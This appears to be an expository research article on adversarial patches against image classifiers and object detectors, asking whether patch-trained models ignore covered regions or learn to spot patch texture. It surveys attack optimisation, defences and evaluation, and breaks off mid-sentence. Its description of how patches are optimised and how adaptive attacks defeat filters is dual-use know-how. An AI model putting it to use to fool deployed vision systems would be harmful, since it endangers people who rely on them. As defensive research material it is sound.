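# Do vision models trained on adversarial patches learn to ignore covered regions, or to recognise the look of a patch?

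## Adversarial patches and training against them

An adversarial patch is a small, visible region of an image, optimised to make a computer-vision model err. An attacker can paste the patch into an image file, or print it and place it in front of a camera. The best-known example comes from *Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017). The team photographed a table with a banana and a notebook on it, and an image classifier (a network that gives a whole image one label) returned "banana" with 97% confidence. When they added a printed sticker to the table, the classifier returned "toaster" with 99% confidence. As a control, the team pasted in an actual picture of a toaster, which changed the classifiers' answers far less often, so the sticker did not work by being a good picture of a toaster.

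Patches also work against object detectors, which draw a box around each object in an image and label it. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, distinguish hiding attacks, which make the detector miss an object, from appearing attacks, which make it report an object that is not there. Sharma, Bian and colleagues (2022) explain in their survey *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks* that a patch made for a classifier usually fails on a detector, because a detector classifies many candidate regions and one conspicuous spot does not disrupt them all. Attackers therefore build patches for each kind of model. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) concludes from a review of the literature that patches are effective in almost every computer-vision task. *Detect and Suppress* (2026) deals with patches that disrupt vision-language-action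 models, which turn camera images and written instructions into a robot's movements.

Patch adversarial training is a defence that changes the model itself. The developer optimises patches against the model and trains it to give correct outputs on images that contain them, producing a patch-trained model. Patch detectors, a separate family of defences, find suspected patches and mask or report them, and can leave the model unchanged.

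### What the attacker may change

Before patches, most research on adversarial attacks concerned changes too faint for a person to notice. The attacker adds a perturbation δ to the whole image x and looks for the one that raises the model's loss the most. (The loss is a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse.) Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, who themselves train against adversarial rectangles, write this older problem as

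max_δ L(f(x + δ; θ), y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

where f is the model, θ its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), y the correct label, L the loss and ε a cap on the size of the perturbation. A common cap is 4/255 per pixel, which means four steps on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255. Every pixel may change, but none by much.

With a patch it is the other way round. Pixels outside a small area keep their values, and pixels inside it may take any value at all. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, the patched image x̃ is

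x̃ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ δ

Here x is the original image and δ holds the content of the patch. The mask m is an array of the same size as the image, with a 1 wherever the patch goes and a 0 everywhere else, and ⊙ multiplies two arrays entry by entry. For a pixel with brightness 0.8 in the image and 0.1 in the patch, the formula gives 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.1 = 0.8 where the mask is 0, which leaves the image unchanged. Where the mask is 1, it gives 0 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.1 = 0.1, so the patch completely replaces the image there.

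That last point does not hold for every method called patch training. In *PBCAT*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) train detectors by adding a masked perturbation to the picture instead of overwriting it. In their main experiments they cap the perturbation at 64/255, about a quarter of the brightness range, so the object still shows through the patch. A model trained this way can get plenty of practice with strange textures, but much less with missing information.

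### One round of training

The steps below follow *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches* (Rao, Stutz and Schiele, 2020). Other methods differ in the details, mainly in how they choose where to put the patch. Rao and colleagues use images of 32 × 32 pixels and patches of 8 × 8 pixels, which cover 6.25% of the image. Each pixel has three colour values, so there are 192 values to adjust in each patch.

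1. The algorithm fills the patch with random values and puts it somewhere outside the central 10 × 10 pixels. It never covers the centre, so that enough of the object stays visible for the label to remain correct.
2. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the patch: for each of the 192 numbers, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply. It keeps only the sign and moves every number by the same fixed amount in the direction that raises the loss. The mask blocks any change outside the patch.
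3. It clips the result. A value that has left the range from 0 to 1 goes back to the nearest end, so that the patch remains a valid picture.
4. It tries moving the patch two pixels up, down, left and right, and computes the loss for each move. It keeps the move that raises the loss most, or leaves the patch alone if no move helps. (A cheaper variant tries a single random direction.)
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4, for 25 passes in all during training.
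6. Now the model's turn comes. Half of the batch consists of clean images and half of patched ones, and an ordinary training step adjusts the weights to lower the loss on both.

Then the next batch arrives and the search starts again, against a model that has just changed. In one line, the whole procedure aims at

min_w { E[ max_{m,δ} L(f((1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ δ; w), y) ] + E[ L(f(x; w), y) ] }

where w stands for the weights and E for the average over training images. The max is the attacker's search in steps 1 to 5, and its usual name is the inner maximisation. The min is step 6. The second term, on clean images, is there to keep the model accurate when nobody is attacking it.

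The formula is defined for the worst possible patch, but the model trains only on patches reached by 25 uphill steps from a random start. If this search rarely finds some harmful patches, the model gets little practice on them.

### One patch for one image, or one for all

Rao and colleagues compute a new patch for each image, called an image-specific patch. The toaster sticker is a universal patch, a single pattern meant to work in any scene. Brown and colleagues made it by maximising the average log-probability of the answer "toaster" over many training images, with the patch at random places, sizes and rotations. An attacker can print a universal patch once and use it without knowing what else the camera will record.

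In the mathematics, the difference is where the maximum stands. With image-specific patches it sits inside the average, as in the formula above. For universal patches, Metzen, Finnie and Hutmacher (2021), in *Meta Adversarial Training against Universal Patches*, put it outside:

max_ξ E[ L(θ, F(x, ξ, r), y) ]

where ξ is the shared patch and F pastes it over a randomly chosen region of x, with r standing for the randomness. A patch made for one image can do at least as much damage to that image as a shared patch of the same size in the same place, so the universal attack is the weaker of the two. The attacker has to make up for that with area: Brown and colleagues note that a reliable universal patch must be much larger than a patch tailored to one image and one position.

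Training against universal patches also takes a lot of computation. The most effective patch depends on the model's weights, which change at every training step, so in principle the developer would have to repeat a search over the whole dataset each time. Some methods reduce this work by occasionally computing a set of patches and reusing it. Metzen and colleagues warn that a model can easily overfit such a set, so that it resists those patches but not new ones.

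### Which patches a test uses

The choice of test patches therefore matters. A tester can reuse patches from training (seen patches), but the model may resist these mostly because it has memorised them. The tester can also use a transferred patch, which was optimised against a different model, or a re-optimised patch, which comes from a new search against the finished model with full access to its weights and gradients. If a patch detector or other filter sits in front of the model, the new search has to account for that too. An attack designed with full knowledge of the defence is called an adaptive attack.

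Transferred patches are popular because one set of ready-made images can be used to test any number of models, but they are a weak test. *ImageNet-Patch* (Pintor, Angioni and colleagues, 2022) optimised ten patches against three classifiers together, each patch aimed at a particular wrong label. The patches produced the intended label for 26% to 61% of images on those three classifiers, but for only 2% to 11% on three other ordinary classifiers, which had not been trained to resist attacks either. The patches exploited weaknesses of the first three networks that the others only partly shared.

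A transferred patch that succeeds shows that the model is vulnerable, but one that fails may mean either that the model is robust or that the patch is poorly suited to it. The second explanation is hard to dismiss for a patch-trained model, because training has changed the weights that a patch from an older model would exploit. Pintor and colleagues describe their benchmark as a fast first approximation and say that attacks on the target model itself measure robustness more accurately.

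A re-optimised test can be too weak if the search for a new patch stops too early. Rao and colleagues guard against this by attacking much harder in testing than in training. For each image, they run 100 steps from each of 30 random starts and 1,000 steps from another three, and they count the model as having failed on that image if any of the 33 attempts succeeds. A patch from a short search also counts as re-optimised, but it is a much milder test.

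### How to read the scores

The main measure for classifiers is robust error, the share of test images that the model mislabels either with or without the attack. If a model mislabels 100 of 1,000 test images with no patch present, and adding patches makes it mislabel another 300, its ordinary error is 10% and its robust error is 40%.

Attack success rate has no single definition. In the same example, counting only images that the model originally got right gives 300 out of 900, or 33%. Now suppose the patch was meant to produce the label "toaster" and did so for 120 of those 300 images, while the other 180 received other wrong labels. Counting only the 120 "toaster" labels, as a share of all images, gives 12%. On MobileNet, one of the ordinary classifiers tested by Pintor and colleagues, the patches cut accuracy from 73.7% to 54.1%, yet their success rate by the second definition was 1.7%.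 A patch can therefore do serious damage despite a low success rate, and two papers' rates are comparable only if both use the same definition.

The usual measure for detectors is AP50 (average precision at 50% overlap), which takes the predicted boxes into account. A predicted box counts as correct if the area it shares with the true box is at least half of the area that the two cover together. A box of the right size that is shifted sideways by half its width still covers half of the true box, but it counts as wrong because the shared area is only a third of the combined area.

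To compute AP50 for, say, people, the tester ranks all predicted boxes by the detector's confidence and goes down the list. Each time a correct box turns up, the tester notes the precision, meaning the share of boxes so far that were correct. People whom the detector never finds contribute zero. Suppose the images contain four people and the ranked boxes are right, right, wrong, right. The precisions are 1, 1 and 3/4, with a zero for the fourth person, and their average is 0.69, or an AP50 of 69%. Now patches hide one more person, and the list becomes right, wrong, right. The precisions are 1 and 2/3, with two zeros, and AP50 drops to 42%. (Benchmarks differ slightly in how they smooth the curve.)

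AP50 falls when a detector misses people and also when it confidently reports people who are not there. Recall, the share of real objects found, falls only when the detector misses objects. Metzen and colleagues report both measures because a patch that makes a detector report false traffic lights can leave recall nearly unchanged.

### Fine noise and broad colour

Describing what patches look like requires the idea of spatial frequency, which is how quickly brightness or colour varies across an image. A sky that fades slowly from blue to white has low spatial frequency, and the grain of television static has high spatial frequency. A Fourier transform splits an image into waves, from very broad to very fine, and shows how much of the image's energy lies at each frequency.

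In natural images most of the energy lies at low frequencies. Random noise spreads its energy evenly, so it has far more fine detail than a photograph, as Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) show in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*. They also trained classifiers on heavily filtered versions of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. With only the low frequencies left, the images looked like simple blobs of colour, but a classifier still got more than 30% of them right. With only high frequencies left, accuracy exceeded 50%, so networks can evidently use fine texture that people can hardly see.

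Attackers partly choose how a patch looks. When the search starts from random noise and adjusts each pixel individually, nothing in particular makes the patch smooth. Attackers who want a smoother patch have to build that into the search, for instance with a total-variation penalty, which increases with the differences between neighbouring pixels. Zheng and colleagues include this penalty in their general formula for universal patches.

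The training objective depends only on the model's answers, not on how the model reaches them. A patch-trained model might learn to rely on whatever is still visible and give little weight to the covered area, whether it is covered by noise, a grey box or somebody's hand. Or it might learn what optimised patches tend to look like and discount only areas with that look. Both kinds of model could score well on patches made in the same way as the training patches. Good scores on those patches therefore wouldn't by themselves show which kind of model the training had produced, or how it would handle a harmful patch that looks like nothing it met in training.

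## What each account says and what it predicts

### Occlusion invariance

A model is occlusion invariant if it gives the same correct answer whatever fills a covered region, provided that the visible remainder is enough to decide. In the notation of the patch formula, with f now standing for the label that the model returns,

f((1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ δ) = y for every allowed mask m and every content δ

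whenever the visible pixels, (1 − m) ⊙ x, suffice to settle the label y. The tester chooses the allowed masks beforehand, for instance all squares of up to 2% of the image. The content δ has no restriction: it may be noise, plain grey, a photograph of a hand or the most harmful patch that exists. A single failure refutes the claim for that image. Trying out contents can never quite prove it, since even a patch of 5 × 5 pixels can take about 10¹⁸⁰ different forms.

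The proviso about visible pixels is hard to apply. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, blanked out one square at a time in photographs of traffic signs. A small network with ordinary training got about 3% of the signs wrong when the square lay at the border, and 50–59% when it lay over the centre. The signs for 30, 50 and 80 look the same with the digits hidden, so a model can't fairly be blamed for confusing them. But when the team trained the same network on images with blanked-out squares, this weakness at the centre disappeared. So in many of those images enough of the symbol had probably stayed visible, and the ordinary network had not learned to use it. Since a model's own mistakes can't settle whether the visible part was enough, another measure is needed, such as people's answers to the same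 covered images.

### Hidden evidence and false evidence

A patch can mislead a model by hiding evidence for the right answer, as a grey box over a banana does, by adding evidence for a wrong one, or both. The toaster sticker on the table left the banana fully visible, so nearly all of its effect came from the evidence it added for "toaster".

Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues (2020), in *PatchGuard*, studied how false evidence misleads ResNet-50, a common image classifier. The network computes a grid of local features, makes a prediction from each, and averages these predictions into a final answer. On ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, patches covering 3% of the pixels raised the share of wrong local predictions from 15% to about 56%, yet 99% of the final answers were wrong. This happened because the patches produced extremely large values for the wrong class at some positions, and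 a few such values can dominate an average.

Ordinary objects can also add false evidence. In *The Elephant in the Room*, Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018) pasted objects cut from photographs into other photographs at many positions and checked whether a detector's other outputs changed. By a fairly lenient criterion, they changed at 20.6% of positions. The figure was 4.5% when the team counted only positions where the pasted object covered none of the originally detected objects, so covering accounts for most of the damage here, but not all of it.

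One of their examples separates the two harms. A detector labelled a partly visible cat as a zebra. Blanking everything outside the cat's box did not change the label. Blanking the pixels inside the box that did not belong to the cat changed the label to "cat", even though no more of the cat was visible.

### Three other ways to resist a patch

If a model has learned a patch-texture shortcut, it gives less weight to regions that look like the training patches and full weight to all others. This shortcut can arise without anyone designing it, and it may be spread across several layers. A harmful patch that looks different from the training patches would keep its full weight.

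*Local Gradients Smoothing* (Naseer, Khan and Porikli, 2018) describes a hand-built gate of this kind. The filter processes the image before it reaches an ordinary classifier, so it shows how a gate behaves but isn't evidence of what patch-trained models learn. It measures how sharply brightness changes between neighbouring pixels, averages this over blocks of 15 × 15 pixels, and dims the sharpest detail in blocks whose average exceeds a threshold. The filter raised ImageNet accuracy from 11% to 71% against patches covering about 2% of the image. Accuracy on clean images fell from 75.6% to 71.1%, because the filter also dims fine detail in the scene itself.

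The filter did much worse once the attacker took it into account. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, found 78% accuracy when they optimised patches of the same size against the classifier alone, and 14% when they optimised them against the filter and classifier together. These figures don't show whether the new patches were smoother, or were noisy but strong enough to do harm even after the filter dimmed them.

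Bounded local influence is a limit on how much any one region can change the output, whatever that region looks like. PatchGuard is a clear example because the limit is part of its design. In ResNet-50, each local feature depends on a window of 483 × 483 pixels, larger than the whole input image, so a small patch can affect most of the features. Xiang and colleagues replaced this network with ones whose features depend on much smaller windows, for instance 17 × 17 pixels, so that a patch affects only a small block of features. For each class, PatchGuard then sets negative evidence to zero, adds up the evidence in every block of that size, deletes the block with the highest total, and sums what is left. It outputs the class with the highest remaining sum.

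A short argument shows why this limits the attacker. Let t be the evidence for some wrong class outside the block that the patch controls, and e the evidence inside it. PatchGuard deletes the block with the highest total, e′, so e′ is at least as large as e. What remains is

t + e − e′ ≤ t

However large the attacker makes e, the wrong class gets no more evidence than it had outside the patch. This holds whatever the patch looks like. But the patch can still erase evidence for the true class, and the deletion removes another block of it, so the guarantee needs plenty of evidence elsewhere. On ImageNet, with patches of up to 2% of the image, PatchGuard classified 54.6% of clean images correctly and guaranteed the right answer for 26.0%. A patch-trained model might acquire a looser, unproven limit of this kind if it learned to keep extreme local values from dominating.

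The remaining possibility is that the model memorises particular patches. In *IPG*, Lee, Na and colleagues (2025) trained the object detector YOLOv5 on images carrying 50 patches that they had optimised to hide objects. On those patches, training reduced the attack success rate, roughly the share of objects that the detector misses, from 62% to 16%. When the team optimised new patches against the trained detector, the rate was 59%, so very little of what the detector had learned carried over.

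With random noise in place of the patches, the rate fell from 53% to 18%. Memory of 50 patterns would not explain this, so perhaps the detector learned to cope with noise in general. However, its average precision (over a range of overlap thresholds) was about 0.75 both with the training patches and with noise, compared with 0.47 on clean validation images. Covering part of a picture should not make objects easier to find, so the tests probably used different images. If some came from training, the detector may have remembered the pictures as well as the patches.

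### A worked example

Suppose a classifier divides an image into sixteen regions and adds up one number from each. Positive numbers favour the true class and negative ones favour a rival, so the answer is right when the total, called the margin, is above zero. On a clean image, every region contributes +1 and the margin is 16. A patch then replaces one region and contributes −20. The margin becomes 15 − 20 = −5, and the answer is wrong. The margin has fallen by 21 points, 1 because the patch hides the region's true evidence and 20 because it adds false evidence.

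The table gives the margin for four versions of the classifier. The capped version limits each region's contribution to between −2 and +2. The gated version ignores any region that looks noisy. The last version ignores whatever covers the scene, which is the simplest way to make a classifier invariant to occlusion.

| Model | Noisy patch (−20) | Smooth patch (−20) | Smooth patch (−8) | Blank box (0) |
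|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | −5 | −5 | 7 | 15 |
| Capped at ±2 | 13 | 13 | 13 | 15 |
| Gated | 15 | −5 | 7 | 15 |
| Ignores the covered region | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |

If tested only with noisy patches, the gated model would score as well as the one that ignores all coverings. An equally strong smooth patch would reveal the difference, but making a patch smooth may weaken it. If the best smooth patch reaches only −8, the gated model survives with a margin of 7, which a tester could mistake for occlusion invariance. The undefended model survives by the same margin, so the patch was too weak to test anything. A blank box is an even worse test because it adds no false evidence, so all four models score 15.

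When strong smooth patches are hard to make, a tester can use images that contain less evidence of the object. If only six of the sixteen regions show the object and the other ten contribute nothing, covering one of the six leaves a margin of 5. The weak smooth patch now lowers the margin to −3 for the undefended and gated models and to 3 for the capped model, while the model that ignores coverings stays at 5.

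A cap makes a model occlusion invariant on images with ample evidence, but may fail on images with less. If an image has three informative regions and a patch covers one, the capped model's total is 2 − 2 = 0, a tie, even though two regions of good evidence are still visible.

In real networks, a patch can change what other parts of the image contribute, as the pasted objects did in the experiments by Rosenfeld and colleagues. The contributions of separate regions therefore don't simply add up.

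### When the occluder is an object in its own right

The definition of occlusion invariance allows every content δ, including pictures of other objects. If a photograph of a toaster covers part of a table with a banana on it, "toaster" is a reasonable answer. An image may contain several objects, but only one label counts as right, so a classifier has to learn to pick the most salient one. Brown and colleagues suspected that patches exploit this, since an optimised patch can be more salient than any real object. They expected that a detector, by contrast, would report a toaster where the patch is and still detect the other objects as usual. The experiments with pasted objects suggest that this was optimistic, though they used ordinary objects rather than optimised patches.

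The right output is clear for a detector, which may give the occluder its own box but should keep the box and label of every other object that is still recognisable. For a classifier, the tester can leave out occluders that belong to one of the model's classes, or compare each patch with an ordinary picture of the same thing. Naturalistic patches need this comparison, because a patch that looks like a dog may change the label to "dog" simply by being a picture of a dog. Comparing it with an unoptimised dog photograph of the same size in the same place shows how much the optimisation added.

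### Checking every pair of blank masks

*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) turns a limited form of occlusion invariance into a guarantee against patches with any content. This is possible because a tester can check blank masks exhaustively, which no one can do for patch contents.

They start with a set of blank masks chosen so that at least one completely covers a patch of a given size, wherever it lies. In the traffic-sign study by Saxena and colleagues, which uses the same method, the images measure 32 × 32 pixels and the patches 5 × 5. Masks of 9 × 9 pixels, spaced five pixels apart in a six-by-six grid, are enough. A classifier has two-mask correctness on an image if it labels the image correctly under every pair of these 36 masks. This takes 666 checks, 630 with two different masks and 36 with a mask paired with itself.

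The check requires a clean image and its true label. When PatchCleanser is in use it has neither, and proceeds as follows.

1. It applies each mask on its own and collects the classifier's answers. If they all agree, it returns that answer.
2. Otherwise it takes each mask whose answer differs from the majority and adds every mask in turn as a second one. If the answer stays the same throughout, it returns that answer.
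3. If no minority answer passes this test, it returns the majority answer.

Suppose the classifier has two-mask correctness on the clean image, and an attacker adds a patch. One of PatchCleanser's masks covers the patch, so the attacked image and the clean image are identical under that mask. The classifier's answer is therefore correct, and it stays correct whichever second mask PatchCleanser adds.

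The answers in step 1 therefore cannot all agree on a wrong label. A wrong minority answer cannot pass step 2, because one of the second masks covers the patch and restores the correct label. If the majority answer is wrong, the answer from the mask that covers the patch is in the minority and passes step 2, so PatchCleanser returns that correct answer instead. On ImageNet, the best version classified 83.9% of clean images correctly and guaranteed a correct label for 62.1% of images against any single square patch covering 2% of the pixels.

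The guarantee covers the whole masking procedure. The classifier inside it may still be fooled by a patch when used alone, and the traffic-sign results suggest that this happens often. Training on blanked-out images raised the share of images with two-mask correctness from 1.7% to 53.5% for the small network. Saxena and colleagues also attacked each network without the masking procedure, using patches optimised against that network. Under this attack, the small network kept 76.1% accuracy with ordinary training and 70.0% with training on blanked-out images, while a ResNet-50 kept 76.6% and 80.7%. The team trained each network only once, so these small differences may be due to chance. Still, the large gain in two-mask correctness came with no comparable gain in accuracy against patches.

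Two-mask correctness is also stricter than occlusion invariance in one respect, because the masks hide much more than the patch does. *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (Saha, Yu and colleagues, 2023) describes a set of nine masks for patches that cover 3% of an image. Each mask covers 20%, and some pairs hide the object completely. No classifier could be guaranteed correct on such an image, even if it handled every 3% patch perfectly. On other images, training with worst-case masks helps. The guarantee doesn't cover a patch larger than the defender planned for, or a second patch, unless the mask set allows for it.

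Another problem is that a blank box can itself influence a model's answer. It contributed zero in the worked example, but Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, found that blacked-out squares pushed a ResNet-50 towards classes such as "maze" and "crossword puzzle". The network was responding to the pattern of black squares, and its answers often changed even when the squares hid unimportant parts of the image. A vision transformer can be tested more cleanly because it processes an image as a set of small tiles, and the tester can remove the covered ones altogether. When Jain and colleagues did this, the transformer mostly kept its original answers. Training a ResNet on images with missing squares also reduced the problem. A model's failure with black boxes may therefore be specific to black boxes, and the model could do better when a leaf or a hand covers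 part of the image.

### Predictions

The next table assumes that enough of the object is visible to recognise it, and that each adversarial patch is strong enough to fool an ordinary model. The smooth and naturalistic patches are kinds not used in training.

| Account | Seen patches | Re-optimised patches | Smooth patches | Naturalistic patches | Benign occluders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion invariance | Right | Right | Right | Right | Right |
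| Patch-texture shortcut | Right | Right if they look like training patches, otherwise wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Like an ordinary model, unless the occluder looks like a patch |
| Bounded local influence | Right if evidence is ample | Right if evidence is ample | Right if evidence is ample | Right if evidence is ample | Right if evidence is ample |
| Memory of particular patches | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Like an ordinary model |

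Good results on seen patches are consistent with every account in the table. Failure on re-optimised patches rules out occlusion invariance, but it could mean either that the model relies on memory of the training patches or that it uses a shortcut whose gate the new patches have evaded. To tell these two explanations apart, a tester has to look at the new patches. If they resemble the training patches and still fool the model, memory is the better explanation.

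Tests with smooth and naturalistic patches can distinguish the shortcut from occlusion invariance, and tests on images with little visible evidence can distinguish occlusion invariance from a mere limit on local influence. If the model uses the shortcut of discounting noisy regions, it should also lose some accuracy on patch-free images where the object itself has a noisy texture, such as gravel or dense leaves.

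A trained model can combine several of these mechanisms. It might slightly limit the influence of every region, heavily discount noisy regions, and memorise a few training patches. A test then measures how much each mechanism contributes, which can vary from image to image.

### Controls for a fair comparison

Comparing different coverings means changing what fills the covered region and keeping everything else fixed. Four things need attention.

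- Area: each covering should take up the same number of pixels. If a leaf covers 10% of the image and a patch covers 2%, a higher error rate with the leaf may only reflect how much it hides.
- Placement: the coverings should appear in the same positions. On the traffic signs, moving one blank square from the border to the centre raised the error rate from about 3% to more than 50%.
- Hidden content: equal area and placement on average are not enough, because a square may hide a face in one picture and empty sky in another. The safest design uses the same image and mask each time and changes only δ. A blank covering belongs in the comparison as a measure of hidden evidence, preferably in several colours, given how ResNet-50 reacted to black.
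- Attack strength: smooth and noisy patches should do similar damage to an ordinary model with the same architecture. The tester should then re-optimise both kinds against the patch-trained model, with equal numbers of steps and restarts. If the smooth patches remain weaker on the ordinary model, their failure on the patch-trained one is weak evidence of invariance, and the tester needs images with smaller margins.

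## Grey boxes, random noise and real objects as occluders

No published study seems to have compared patch-trained and ordinary models on the same images while changing only what fills the covered area, but several experiments make part of that comparison. Most test whether a model that copes with harmless coverings also resists optimised patches, and hardly any test whether a patch-trained model also copes with grey boxes, leaves or hands.

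### Training on squares of noise

Rao and colleagues compared their patch training with a simpler method that uses random noise. They trained ResNet-20, a small image classifier, from scratch on two sets of small images, CIFAR-10 (ten classes, such as ships and dogs) and GTSRB (43 kinds of German traffic sign). One network was trained only on ordinary images, and another was trained with 8 × 8 squares of random pixel values at random positions. Since the search for an optimised patch also starts from random values, the main difference between noise training and patch training at random positions is the 25 search steps.

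The team then attacked every network with re-optimised patches at random positions, making 33 attempts on each of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and 1,273 traffic signs. The table shows the percentage of wrong answers.

| Training | CIFAR-10, no patch | CIFAR-10, attacked | Signs, no patch | Signs, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 9.7 | 100.0 | 2.7 | 95.4 |
| Squares of random noise | 9.1 | 99.7 | 2.0 | 69.2 |
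| Optimised patches, one fixed position | 10.1 | 82.1 | 2.1 | 85.6 |
| Optimised patches, random positions | 9.1 | 60.9 | 2.1 | 11.3 |
| Optimised patches, optimised positions | 8.8 | 39.6 | 2.7 | 7.4 |

Noise training gave almost no protection against these attacks on CIFAR-10. It helped somewhat on the signs, but patch training at random positions helped far more. This is likely because a small square of noise near the edge hides little and adds little false evidence. An ordinary network probably classifies most images with such squares correctly already, so it has little to learn from them.

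Patch training also caused almost no loss of accuracy on clean images, whereas adversarial training against faint changes to the whole image usually lowers it. Rao and colleagues suspect this is because patched images differ enough from clean ones that the two don't interfere in training.

### What a longer attack reveals

Noise training looks much better when the attack is weak. With 10 search steps and three restarts on CIFAR-10, robust error was 96.9% for the ordinary network and 54.7% for the noise-trained one. After 1,000 steps, the noise-trained network's error rose to 97.5%. Training on noise had made harmful patches harder to find but had not eliminated them.

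The network trained on optimised patches at random positions has a milder form of the same problem. Its robust error was 16.4% after 10 steps and 18.1% after 100, but rose to 37.9% after 500 and 57.2% after 1,000. This network was clearly not occlusion invariant on CIFAR-10, because these patches leave the middle of the object visible, and an occlusion-invariant network would have stayed near the clean error of 9.1% however long the search ran. On the signs, the best patch-trained network came much closer to occlusion invariance, with 7.4% robust error against 2.7% clean error.

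The length of the search during training also matters. Rao and colleagues allowed each method 50 passes through the network. On CIFAR-10, training at random positions with 50 search steps reduced robust error to 30.6%, compared with 39.6% for training at optimised positions with 25 steps. On the signs, the longer search brought no gain (12.8% against 11.3%).

Training with patches at a single position gives a hint about what a network learns. On the signs, the network trained only with patches near the top left corner had an error rate of 3.0% when the test patch was there, but 85.6% when it could be elsewhere. ResNet-20 applies the same filters across the whole image, so if the network had learned to recognise patch texture in general, it should have resisted patches at other positions too. It may instead have learned to give that corner little weight. Or it may have learned very little,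 because patches in that corner were weak even against the ordinary network, which had an error rate of only 12.5% there.

None of these patches, in training or testing, covers the central 10 × 10 pixels. Rao and colleagues say they needed this rule because accuracy dropped significantly without it, for example in the noise-trained network. The networks never had to recognise an object with its centre covered, so we can't tell from the results whether they could. Rao and colleagues also don't report any separate test of the patch-trained networks with grey boxes, noise or real objects.

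### Putting the patch where a grey box does most harm

Wu and colleagues did the opposite and looked for the positions where covering the image does the most harm. Their method, Defense against Occlusion Attacks, slides a plain grey rectangle over the training image to find where it raises the loss most, then fixes the rectangle there and optimises the pixels inside it. Optimising the pixels at every position would take far too long. A faster version tries the grey rectangle only at the 10 or 30 positions where the loss is most sensitive to the pixels. In their examples with faces, the rectangles cover the eyes or the upper lip, and Wu and colleagues remark that people would also find these faces harder to recognise. The network therefore has to cope with both missing and false evidence.

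They trained one network to tell ten people apart, using rectangles that covered about 10% of the picture, and another to recognise 16 types of American road sign, using rectangles that covered about 5%. The test attacks had other shapes: spectacle frames on faces, several small stickers on stop signs, and square universal patches of various sizes. All of them were simulated digitally. After 1,000 steps of the sticker attack on 40 stop signs, the ordinary network still recognised 25% of the signs, and the best of the networks trained with rectangles recognised 90.5%. That network's accuracy on clean road signs of all types was 92.5%, compared with 98.7% for the ordinary network.

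The results with universal patches, in per cent of correct answers, depend heavily on size:

| Network | No patch | 10% of image | 15% | 20% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, ordinary | 99.3 | 41.2 | 19.4 | 9.8 | 5.8 |
| Faces, trained on 100 × 50 rectangles | 99.3 | 97.8 | 97.2 | 81.2 | 24.2 |
| Signs, ordinary | 98.4 | 58.6 | 40.7 | 33.1 | 22.5 |
| Signs, trained on 7 × 7 squares | 94.7 | 88.4 | 81.8 | 72.3 | 58.7 |

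These large gains carried over from rectangles to spectacle frames and scattered stickers, which is evidence that the network doesn't simply recognise a patch by its rectangular outline. But the attacker filled the frames, stickers and squares by gradient search, just as the training algorithm filled its rectangles. A network that recognises the texture of optimised patches could therefore do as well on these tests as one that ignores whatever covers the scene.

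The steep fall on faces between 20% and 25% is hard to interpret for a related reason. A patch of that size hides much of the face, but it also has more room for false evidence than the rectangles used in training. (The size of the drop also depends on the training rectangle. After training on 70 × 70 squares, accuracy fell from 63.2% to 44.1%.) Testing the same network with plain grey squares of each size would show how much of the loss comes from hiding alone. Training another network on only the grey rectangles, in the same harmful positions, would also help. The main comparisons by Wu and colleagues include neither.

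### Training with the worst blank masks

PatchCleanser, a defence that covers an image with pairs of blank masks, comes close to that second experiment. It trains its classifier on images with two blank squares at random positions. Saha and colleagues noticed that classifiers trained this way still failed on some images where the masks left enough of the object visible to recognise it.

Their remedy, Greedy Cutout, searches for harmful mask positions during training. With a set of nine masks, it tries each one and keeps the mask that raises the loss most. It then tries adding each of the other eight and again keeps the worst. This takes 17 passes through the network, compared with 45 for checking every combination. The classifier then trains on the image with both masks in place. As in patch training, an inner maximisation looks for the worst case, but here the contents of the masks are fixed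 and only their positions vary.

On ImageNet, with patches covering up to 3% of the image, Greedy Cutout raised the share of images with a guaranteed correct answer from 58.1% to 62.3% for a vision transformer and from 50.9% to 56.6% for a ResNet. Clean accuracy fell by about one percentage point or less. Choosing randomly from the same masks gave 58.3% and 50.3%, so the gain came from choosing harmful mask positions.

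Covering the region that a saliency map marks as most important worked less well than Greedy Cutout. With nine masks, the guarantee for the ResNet was 46.9%, against 51.2% for Greedy Cutout and 45.1% for random masks. Saha and colleagues had expected something like this, because the long edges of a mask can also influence the classifier, depending on what lies next to them. Hiding the most important part of an image with a blank mask is therefore not always the most harmful choice.

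All these figures are for a classifier inside PatchCleanser. In the traffic-sign study by Saxena and colleagues, training on blank masks gave the bare classifiers no reliable protection against patches. With PatchCleanser switched on, the same training helped both networks clearly: accuracy under attack rose from 72.8% to 80.9% for the small one and from 74.6% to 85.7% for the ResNet-50. (They had optimised the patches against the bare classifiers. An attack that took the masking into account might do more damage.)

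So the networks had learned to make better use of a partial view, which helped once a mask had removed the patch. This fits the idea that coping with missing information and resisting misleading information are different abilities.

### A network with a model of occluders

In one study, robustness to natural occlusion did come with robustness to patches. Cosgrove, Kortylewski and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Out of the Box*, tested compositional networks, or CompNets, which earlier researchers had designed to recognise partly hidden objects. A CompNet uses an ordinary classifier, VGG16, to compute a grid of local features. For each class, it has a model of which features to expect at each position. It also has an occluder model, built from features of random natural photographs that contain none of the objects in question. At each position, the network uses whichever model explains the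 feature better. Leaving out some details, the score for class y is

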